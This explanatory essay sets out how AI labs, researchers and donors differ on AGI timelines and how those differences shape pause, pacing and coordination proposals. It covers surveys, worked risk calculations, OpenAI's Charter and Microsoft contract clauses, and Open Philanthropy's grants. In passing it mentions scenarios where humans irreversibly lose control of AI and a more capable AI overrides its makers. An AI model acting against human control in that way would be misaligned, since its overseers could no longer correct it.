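# How AI developers, university researchers and donors differ over when AGI will come and what it is for, and how this affects calls to slow AI development

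## The groups, their forecasts and the measures they ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Unlike earlier systems, which each did one kind of thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces, an AGI could move from one job to another as a person does. A handful of companies are now openly trying to build it. Others study the technology in universities, or fund research on its effects and campaign over its regulation. These groups differ widely over when AGI will come and whether anyone should try to build it.

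Some people in each group have called for AI development to pause or slow down. Support for this depends partly on when people expect AGI, with those who expect it in three years more inclined to want a slowdown than those who expect it in thirty. But it also depends on several other judgements, and people who expect AGI at the same time often disagree about those.

### Who takes part

Developers, also called frontier laboratories, are the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders tend to give the earliest dates for AGI. In early 2025 they expected it within two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They see new systems before anyone else and have been more right than most about recent progress, but they also raise money on the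 promise of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the firms with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending is only weak evidence that the dates are right.

Industry leaders disagree with each other, though. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that models trained to predict text cannot reach human level, and that AI will take several years, perhaps a decade or much longer, to get there. Sarma and colleagues found that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

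Academics divide largely by discipline. Most machine-learning researchers publish no forecasts, so the best evidence of what they expect comes from surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. The sample includes authors from industry as well as universities. Scholars of AI ethics and society mostly study systems already in use. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for programs that produce fluent text without understanding it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did.

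Safety academics take the prospect of AGI seriously and ask how people could control it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), written at the Australian National University, found overlapping research agendas at Berkeley, Oxford, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. These agendas repeatedly addressed how to give a system the right goals and how to build it so that it lets people correct their mistakes. These problems are the core of alignment, the field's term for making a system's aims and behaviour fit what its makers or users intend.

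Donors disagree over which harms from AI to worry about. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports work on catastrophic risks. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecasting model, built for the foundation, gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have backed work on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, and helped start the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google. Campaign groups, many of which rely on donors' money, press for laws. The Future of Life Institute published one of the two widely signed open letters on AI safety in 2023, PauseAI organises street protests, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a global ban on advanced AI.

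People and money move between these groups. In 2018 Everitt and colleagues listed under OpenAI's name a safety agenda that Amodei had led; he and other former OpenAI staff have since founded Anthropic. Ege Erdil worked on economic models at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and then co-founded the start-up Mechanize. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to the test did not know this at the time. Philanthropic gifts helped fund RAND's study. Sarma and colleagues worry that shared networks and incentives lead forecasters to make the same errors. If so, five groups that agree on a date may provide weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would.

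### What exactly they forecast

AGI is a loose term, so each forecaster has to define it. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it by comparison with a well-educated adult and score models in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Donors often prefer the term "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

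Grace and colleagues asked their survey respondents about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. The respondents' even-odds date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although the two ought to fall close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the name HLMI for a lower bar, machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

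Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, a level beyond all of these. People also disagree about how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Much depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. This might compress years of progress into months, or it might be held back by shortages of chips, data and ideas.

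Forecasters can also have different stages of the same development in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Definitions also affect policy advice. In war games in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

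### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

A "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI or a similar milestone arrives. People usually summarize it by the median, the date by which that person gives the milestone a 50% chance. The median doesn't show how likely the person thinks much earlier or later dates are. Respondents to the Grace survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027, four years after they answered. As of February 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition of AGI includes robotic skills, but 80,000 Hours complains that it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific ideas.

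Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The median forecast was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The researchers do not know which wording gives the better answer, so they averaged the two.

Forecasters' track records have not settled when AGI will come either. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031 at one point, while Erdil argued that AGI was several decades away. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did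 slightly better, but the difference was within the range of chance.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that when experts keep disagreeing like this, people should hold a broad timeline rather than a short or long one. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* reports his own 80% range as 3 to 100 years. A range that wide is hard to plan around, but it has a practical use, because someone who holds it can think AGI is probably distant and still want protection in case it comes soon.

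### What they want from AGI

People's aims differ too, and four of them recur throughout the debate.

Developers most often say they want to build AGI for its benefits. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists possible benefits, including cures for all diseases and therapies against ageing, and notes that 170,000 people die each day.

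Others want to build AGI before a rival company or country does. They can want this without being very enthusiastic about AGI or sure when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues suggest that some firms may be spending because they think falling behind a competitor would be catastrophic, without having concluded that AGI is close.

A third position is to build AGI only when someone can show that it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares belong in this group, even though they call for a ban. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

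Finally, some people would not aim at AGI at all. Eric Drexler has sketched a way to keep AI systems specialised, so that society gets their services without a general agent that makes long-term plans. According to Everitt and colleagues, Bostrom and the writer Gwern have answered that the incentive to make a specialised tool more general will be too strong, especially where several organisations compete. Critics who see no coherent threshold behind the word AGI have a different reason to pick other targets. A system may write expert code and fail at simple physical reasoning, so a single threshold would be a poor measure of either skill.

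A group can have several of these aims at once. For example, a company that wants the benefits of AGI and also fears a rival may sincerely prefer a slower pace but still refuse to slow down alone.

### Pause, pacing, thresholds and coordination

A pause stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows development without stopping it. A threshold condition does not restrict developers until a model reaches a stated capability, and then requires stronger safeguards or a stop. In coordination, rival companies or states accept the same limit so that none of them loses by keeping it.

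In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) compares specific versions of these measures, most of them from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. One is a temporary pause during which all of a company's computing power serves its customers. Another sets floors, or minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. In the group's example, at least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for building stronger models. A lag rule lets a company use only older models, nine months behind in the group's example, to help with its AI research. A risk ceiling caps the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, for example at 1% per month. An inspector can check floors by seeing how a company divides its chips, but a ceiling requires outside assessors to estimate the danger itself, which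 is much harder.

Threshold conditions differ from the other measures because they don't require a forecast. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties stricter protocols to specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These rules work the same way whether a capability appears next year or in 2045. Their weakness is that people have to agree on the threshold in advance and act when a model crosses it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have already passed milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that none of them on its own changed policy very much.

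### From a date to a measure

Toby Ord's views show that a person's AGI forecast and policy views can be only loosely related. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he says transformative AI is likely a decade away, and he also thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible. Whether someone asks for a pause depends on when they expect AGI, but also on how bad they think failure would be, how much extra time would help, whether rivals would continue anyway, and what would be lost by waiting.

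Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from very low to near certain, the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI if development runs at full speed from automated programming to systems that beat top experts at almost everything. Others hold that even a one-in-ten risk would justify an indefinite moratorium, so the date of AGI's arrival hardly matters to them.

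The value of extra time is the judgement with the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In Gan's scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than on estimates from data, the final model starts out about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety work must halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with every chip devoted to it, so the safety work needs at least 17 months. The whole development is allowed up to 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator would have to commit to the rule before learning whether safety research is productive enough.

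Bostrom finds a pattern here that is easy to miss. Where safety research goes very fast, a short wait is enough. Where it goes very slowly, waiting gains so little that in most cases his model favours an early launch. The longest delays pay off in between. (If the initial risk is extreme and research achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch.)

The delay people will accept also depends on what they expect rivals to do. Gan's 12 months is the lead that a leading company or country could give up without being overtaken, since the AI Futures Project thinks a competitor would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. People who expect rivals to continue will think that pausing alone would help those rivals, and will either oppose it or ask for coordination. On the same timeline, someone who thinks a treaty is achievable can accept a much longer delay.

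Bostrom has made the most explicit case that delaying superintelligence would let people die who could have been saved. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises expected lifespan when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If life expectancy after the launch were 60 years, the threshold would fall to one in three. The calculation also counts only people who already exist. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has left out other important factors, including the view that future generations matter, which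 makes extinction a far greater loss than a delay. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Waiting also has more ordinary drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large, established companies over start-ups, and defensive uses of AI that never reach anyone. These losses are spread widely, and nobody can count the inventions that people did not pursue.

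### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the date and the need for time interact. The numbers are illustrative and no one's forecast. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, with a median of m years from now. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/m). Suppose also that adequate safeguards need S more years of work. Without any delay, the chance that AGI comes first is 1 − 2^(−S/m). Now let a pause hold AGI back for d years while safety work goes on. Only S − d years of exposure remain, and for any d up to S the risk becomes

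1 − 2^(−(S − d)/m).

The table gives the result for a two-year delay. A median of 3 years is within the range that company leaders gave in early 2025. A median of 24 years is the time from the 2023 Grace survey to its HLMI date of 2047. The constant-chance assumption fits that survey fairly well, because it implies a 10% chance of HLMI within about 3.6 years, close to the respondents' 10% date of 2027.

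| Safety work still needed (S) | Median time to AGI (m) | Risk with no delay | Risk with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 50% | 21% |
| 3 years | 24 years | 8% | 3% |
| 10 years | 3 years | 90% | 84% |
| 10 years | 24 years | 25% | 21% |

If the safeguards need three more years of work, a two-year pause removes 29 percentage points of risk for someone who expects AGI in three years, and between five and six for someone who expects it in 24 years. If they need ten more years, the pause removes about six points for the first person and between four and five for the second. The value of a pause therefore depends as much on the work still needed as on the expected date of AGI. Someone who expects AGI in three years but thinks the safeguards need ten gains about as little from the pause as someone who expects AGI in 24 years and thinks the safeguards need three.

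Under the formula, a further year of delay is most valuable when the median forecast for AGI is about 0.7 times the time the remaining work will take, or roughly seven years if ten years of work are left. Someone who still expects ten years of work but lowers their median from seven years to three should therefore see less value in each of the first few years of delay, and more in a delay that lasts until the work is done. Fear of early AGI can therefore lead someone to support an open-ended ban rather than a short pause.

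The example leaves out a lot. It treats S as a known number and safeguards as worthless until they are complete. It also assumes that a year of safety work achieves the same whenever it happens. Amodei argues that today's models already make such work far more productive than it was a few years ago; if he is right, a pause late in development would be worth more than one now. The yearly chance of arrival would probably rise if AI systems took over more of AI research. The example also omits rivals, who would shorten d if they ignored the pause. Computing power would keep growing during the delay. In Gan's scenario, a company that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. A company that returned to its old share after a pause would therefore move faster than before, so a two-year pause might postpone AGI by less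 than two years. A pause would stop the risk of training new models, but those already in use would remain dangerous. The formula also omits how bad failure would be and what people lose by waiting.

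## Those who expected AGI found institutes and laboratories, 2000 to 2021

In the early 2000s most AI researchers worked on particular problems, such as recognising speech, and saw human-level intelligence as a distant goal. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe human-level intelligence as a long-term guiding idea that only a "small minority" pursued directly. They include a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which marked fifty years of AI research and drew many of the field's best-known figures. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

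The minority called its subject artificial general intelligence and held its own conferences. People in or close to this group later founded several of the organisations that now try to build AGI or make it safe.

### Early surveys

Seth Baum and two colleagues questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009, most of them active AI researchers. According to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A machine passes this test if people cannot tell it from a person in a written conversation. Baum's team told respondents who asked about the conversation's length to assume an hour, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. When asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, respondents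 moved their dates by only a few years. They disagreed about how likely AGI was to harm humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it first.

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would reach HLMI in its lower sense, which covers most professions rather than every task. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be, assuming that such machines will one day exist. The last column below shows the average probability each group gave to the worst option, an existential catastrophe.

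| Group | Answered | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Attendees of a philosophy-of-AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |

The samples are small, but they suggest that the early AGI community differed from the rest of the field more over how much AGI would change than over when it would arrive. The AGI attendees' 50% date was only ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching HLMI, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. AGI attendees thought a catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited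 authors did, but they also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome (28% against 20%).

### Who joins and who answers

Published predictions show a wider gap in dates. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted a MIRI collection of forecasts by who had made them. Among predictions since 2000, the median year by which human-level AI became more likely than not was 2033 for people working on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. These forecasts were made over at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had to turn loosely worded statements into dates. People who think human-level AI is a century away also have little reason to publish a prediction.

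The gap could arise even if nobody reasoned badly. Suppose every researcher makes an honest but uncertain estimate of when AGI could arrive, and some estimates are too early and others too late. The people with the earliest estimates have the most reason to work on AGI, so more of them enter the field. AI Impacts points out that the field's forecasts will then be too optimistic on average. Specialists may also expect AGI sooner because they know more about it. Comparing dates is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

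A similar selection affects who answers a survey. AGI attendees were about 20% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited but 42% of those who answered. The overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees' median and at least eight years earlier than any other group's. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out whether others had stayed away for the same reason, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three then answered, one expecting HLMI later than the median for their group and two expecting it earlier, and three answers are far too few to settle the question.

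The computer scientist Toby Walsh suspected that AGI enthusiasts had skewed the earlier survey toward early dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition of HLMI but surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news article about a computer that had beaten top poker players. Their date was 2039, close to the earlier survey's 2040.

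Walsh's results fit his suspicion but do not prove it, because he did not survey AGI specialists. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave 2050, so the presence of AGI enthusiasts in that survey can explain only about ten of the 21 years between 2040 and 2061. Some of the rest may come from how Walsh asked, since he offered a fixed list of dates, while Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000. His respondents had also just judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, which may have reminded them how varied human work is.

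The two surveys led to different advice. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare for automation than the public feared. He also wanted to dampen expectations, since funders had abandoned AI before when progress disappointed them. Müller and Bostrom called for research into the effects of superintelligence before it was too late. They argued that this was worthwhile unless someone had a compelling reason to think that progress would stop or that superintelligence would be good for humanity. Their advice would have been the same if the date had been 2061 instead of 2040. None of them used the surveys to call for a pause in AI development.

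### What the founders wanted

Selection for belief in AGI is probably stronger among founders than among survey respondents, because founders stake years of work on AGI being possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped start the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. He soon came to believe that such an AI would be dangerous unless its makers worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name, MIRI, in 2013. By 2018, according to Everitt and colleagues, its main agenda concerned the mathematical foundations of AGI, including how a machine should reason when it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows.

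Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. They described their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Legg had earlier worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a formal definition of intelligence, stated informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Everitt and colleagues warn that, by this definition, the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will usually get its way, so people could lose out to a machine that is better at achieving goals.

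Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI began as a non-profit the following year. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders saw both "tremendous benefits" and risks in AGI and thought a public charity was the best way to pursue it. The company wrote this ten years later, while defending plans to change its structure, so the letter may make the original aim seem clearer than it was. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* describes the original purpose as benefiting society by making research findings public and royalty-free. In 2018 OpenAI made AGI its explicit goal. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that the company had no current timeline for AGI and that many people still saw the idea as far-fetched science fiction.

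When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, they presented it as a safety and research company that would build reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

None of these founding aims depended on AGI arriving in a particular year. The founders needed to think that AGI was possible within their working lives and that its effects would be enormous. People who held both beliefs still chose different work, and Yudkowsky changed his aim from hastening AGI to making it safe.

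### The case for building first

*An Open Letter*, by the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain, quotes an early email about what became OpenAI. The email shows why a founder might build AGI despite thinking it could be catastrophic. Its writer doubts that anyone can stop humanity from developing AI, and concludes that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. The writer proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world.

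This argument assumes that somebody will build AGI anyway, that whoever builds it first will have a large influence on what follows, and that the newcomers will be more careful than the people they overtake. On this view, a group that stays out of the race leaves the decisions to people who care less about safety. OpenAI added in its April 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the outcome, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

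Critics object that every newcomer also speeds up the race. A new laboratory competes for staff and money, and its results show others what is possible. Existing companies then have more reason to hurry and less time for safety work. The assumption that nobody can stop AI may also be partly self-fulfilling, if each company continues because it expects the others to.

The disagreement is about whether a careful new laboratory lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careless laboratory would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached AGI first, and a careful one a 10% chance. A careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of winning lowers the overall risk by five percentage points (a quarter of the 20-point difference). But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and the haste adds more than five points to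 the risk whoever wins, the newcomer raises the overall risk. Nobody has measured either effect. The case for entering is stronger for someone who thinks rivals will reach AGI within three years anyway, because the newcomer can then shorten the time for safety work by three years at most. It could shorten that time by much more if AGI is otherwise 30 years away.

The history of the laboratories fits the objection but does not prove it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and some of their staff later left to build Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, so Google had two more competitors. Google's researchers might have moved just as fast without them, and less safety work might have been published if Google's laboratory had been the only one. Anthropic answers that it can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete over safety as well.

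Staying at the cutting edge can also change the people who were supposed to be careful. OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could raise, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with limits on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Mint reports that several investors provided a further $6.6 billion in late 2024, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary business. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but it left out the word "safely" in the next year's filing.

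### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The Charter partly answers the objection about racing. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development becoming a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

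If the promise worked as intended, the leading project would no longer have to worry about OpenAI catching up. It could use some of its lead to take precautions, with help from OpenAI's staff and perhaps its computers. This would be a form of coordination between two developers, though it would not slow anyone else.

Under the Charter's two-year trigger, a disagreement over a forecast could decide whether OpenAI had to give up its main business, whereas a laboratory can normally disagree with a forecast and carry on as before. The trigger is met when the median forecast for the rival's success is less than two years away. If the yearly chance is constant, as in the earlier worked example, someone whose median forecast for AGI is three years away gives it only a 37% chance of arriving within two. That person could think AGI alarmingly close and still conclude that the promise did not apply.

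The promise is also hard to trigger in a close race. If four equally advanced laboratories were certain that one of them would build AGI within two years, each would have only a 25% chance of being first. If "success" means being first, none of them would pass the 50% threshold. The trigger therefore works well when one laboratory is clearly ahead, but badly in the crowded race that OpenAI said it feared.

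OpenAI has to make the forecast and also has the most to lose from it. It would have to conclude that a rival was ahead and careful enough to deserve its help. The Charter does not name an outside judge for either question.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan to reorganise did not mention the promise, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware then required the new for-profit corporation to adopt the whole Charter as a condition of not opposing the change, which OpenAI completed in October 2025. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain also observes that the promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the corporation's certificate of incorporation. The non-profit also lost its special right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built, though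 it kept a say over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt the release of a model.

The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although the company's leaders had begun to describe cooperation differently. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) does not repeat it. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This could lead to a joint halt, but Altman does not say what probability or time limit would trigger one. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards under which developers would keep competing.

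### The AGI clauses with Microsoft

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft also gave AGI a practical meaning. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft would get products developed before AGI, while OpenAI would keep AGI for its mission.

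The ordinary meaning of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars, so OpenAI and Microsoft set out how to decide whether it had been reached. Mezha.Media's *Як тільки OpenAI досягне AGI, Microsoft втратить доступ до нових моделей компанії*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *Wired*, describes the terms. OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI as its Charter defines it. A further test was whether the system could generate more than $100 billion in profit, enough to reward Microsoft and the other investors. Microsoft had to agree that this test was met but could not refuse without good reason, and a court would settle any dispute. If the declaration stood, Microsoft would lose access to new models. Microsoft also could not develop its own AGI while the contract lasted.

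The two companies accepted these terms partly because they disagreed about when AGI would come. OpenAI's leaders thought it was realistic in the medium term, so they valued the right to keep it. Microsoft's leaders thought it was far off and saw little risk of losing anything before the contract ended in 2030.

By 2025 the risk looked less remote. Altman predicted that someone would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's second term, and Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its office software and cloud services. OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny that it had been achieved. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, which gave Microsoft a chance to renegotiate.

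Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft received rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

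The companies removed those remaining links six months later. In its April 2026 announcement, Microsoft described OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that the expert panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can now obtain one. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not it builds AGI.

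## Donors put dates on AGI and fund accordingly, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI relied on donations before Microsoft invested in it. One early donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), had decided to fund AI work based on a forecast. It chooses causes by comparing how much good its money could do in each, so its staff had to estimate how likely AI was to transform the world within a period they could plan for.

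### A one-in-ten chance

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at at least 1%. He counted AI as transformative if it could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs at about the cost of human workers. AI that could do only the work of scientists would also count if it led to a technology as important as those behind the Industrial Revolution.

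Survey results were consistent with this. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2024. But Karnofsky suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, and he relied more on long conversations with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other early-career researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce and discussed how it might come to reproduce each one. The list was not clearly long, several problems might share a solution, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. The group's combined views implied a chance of at least 10%.

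Karnofsky admitted that his three advisers were close friends, fairly junior, and not a representative sample. He did not publish the conversations, so outsiders could not check them. The selection effect that can skew AGI researchers' forecasts may also have skewed the advisers' forecasts. He defended his conclusion by saying that other researchers had given few signs of finding it unreasonable, and that he would have given a much lower figure if the list of problems had been longer and more varied.

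Open Philanthropy used the forecast to justify funding under its three tests for a cause: how important it is, how neglected it is, and how likely work on it is to succeed. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the stakes were high enough to justify funding despite a 90% chance that nothing transformative would happen in 20 years. He considered 20 years urgent for a foundation because new research fields grow slowly. On the third test, he had once thought that AI methods would change too much for present safety research to matter, but that objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years.

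Karnofsky would still have funded the field without the forecast, but at a lower priority. He wanted more technical safety research and policy analysis, and he did not ask anyone to slow down. He expected AI progress to have mostly good effects, and he worried that publicity about its dangers could bring premature or counterproductive regulation.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, began overseeing its safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), most of the benefit would come from this partnership, since OpenAI had other funding. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and the study of future policy problems.

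The case for the grant depended partly on timelines. Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years or sooner, and that OpenAI would then probably be far more influential than groups that only studied risk. This argument rests on an unlikely case. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, a grant that helps only in that case must do more than ten times as much good there as a grant that helps whatever the date to be the better choice. Open Philanthropy published no such calculation, but it sized its grants as if OpenAI might do that much good. MIRI, which studied risk and built no competitive models, received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, while OpenAI received eight times as much.

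Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. One of the people whose judgement had supported the 10% figure therefore worked for the largest recipient of the money, so the advice was not independent.

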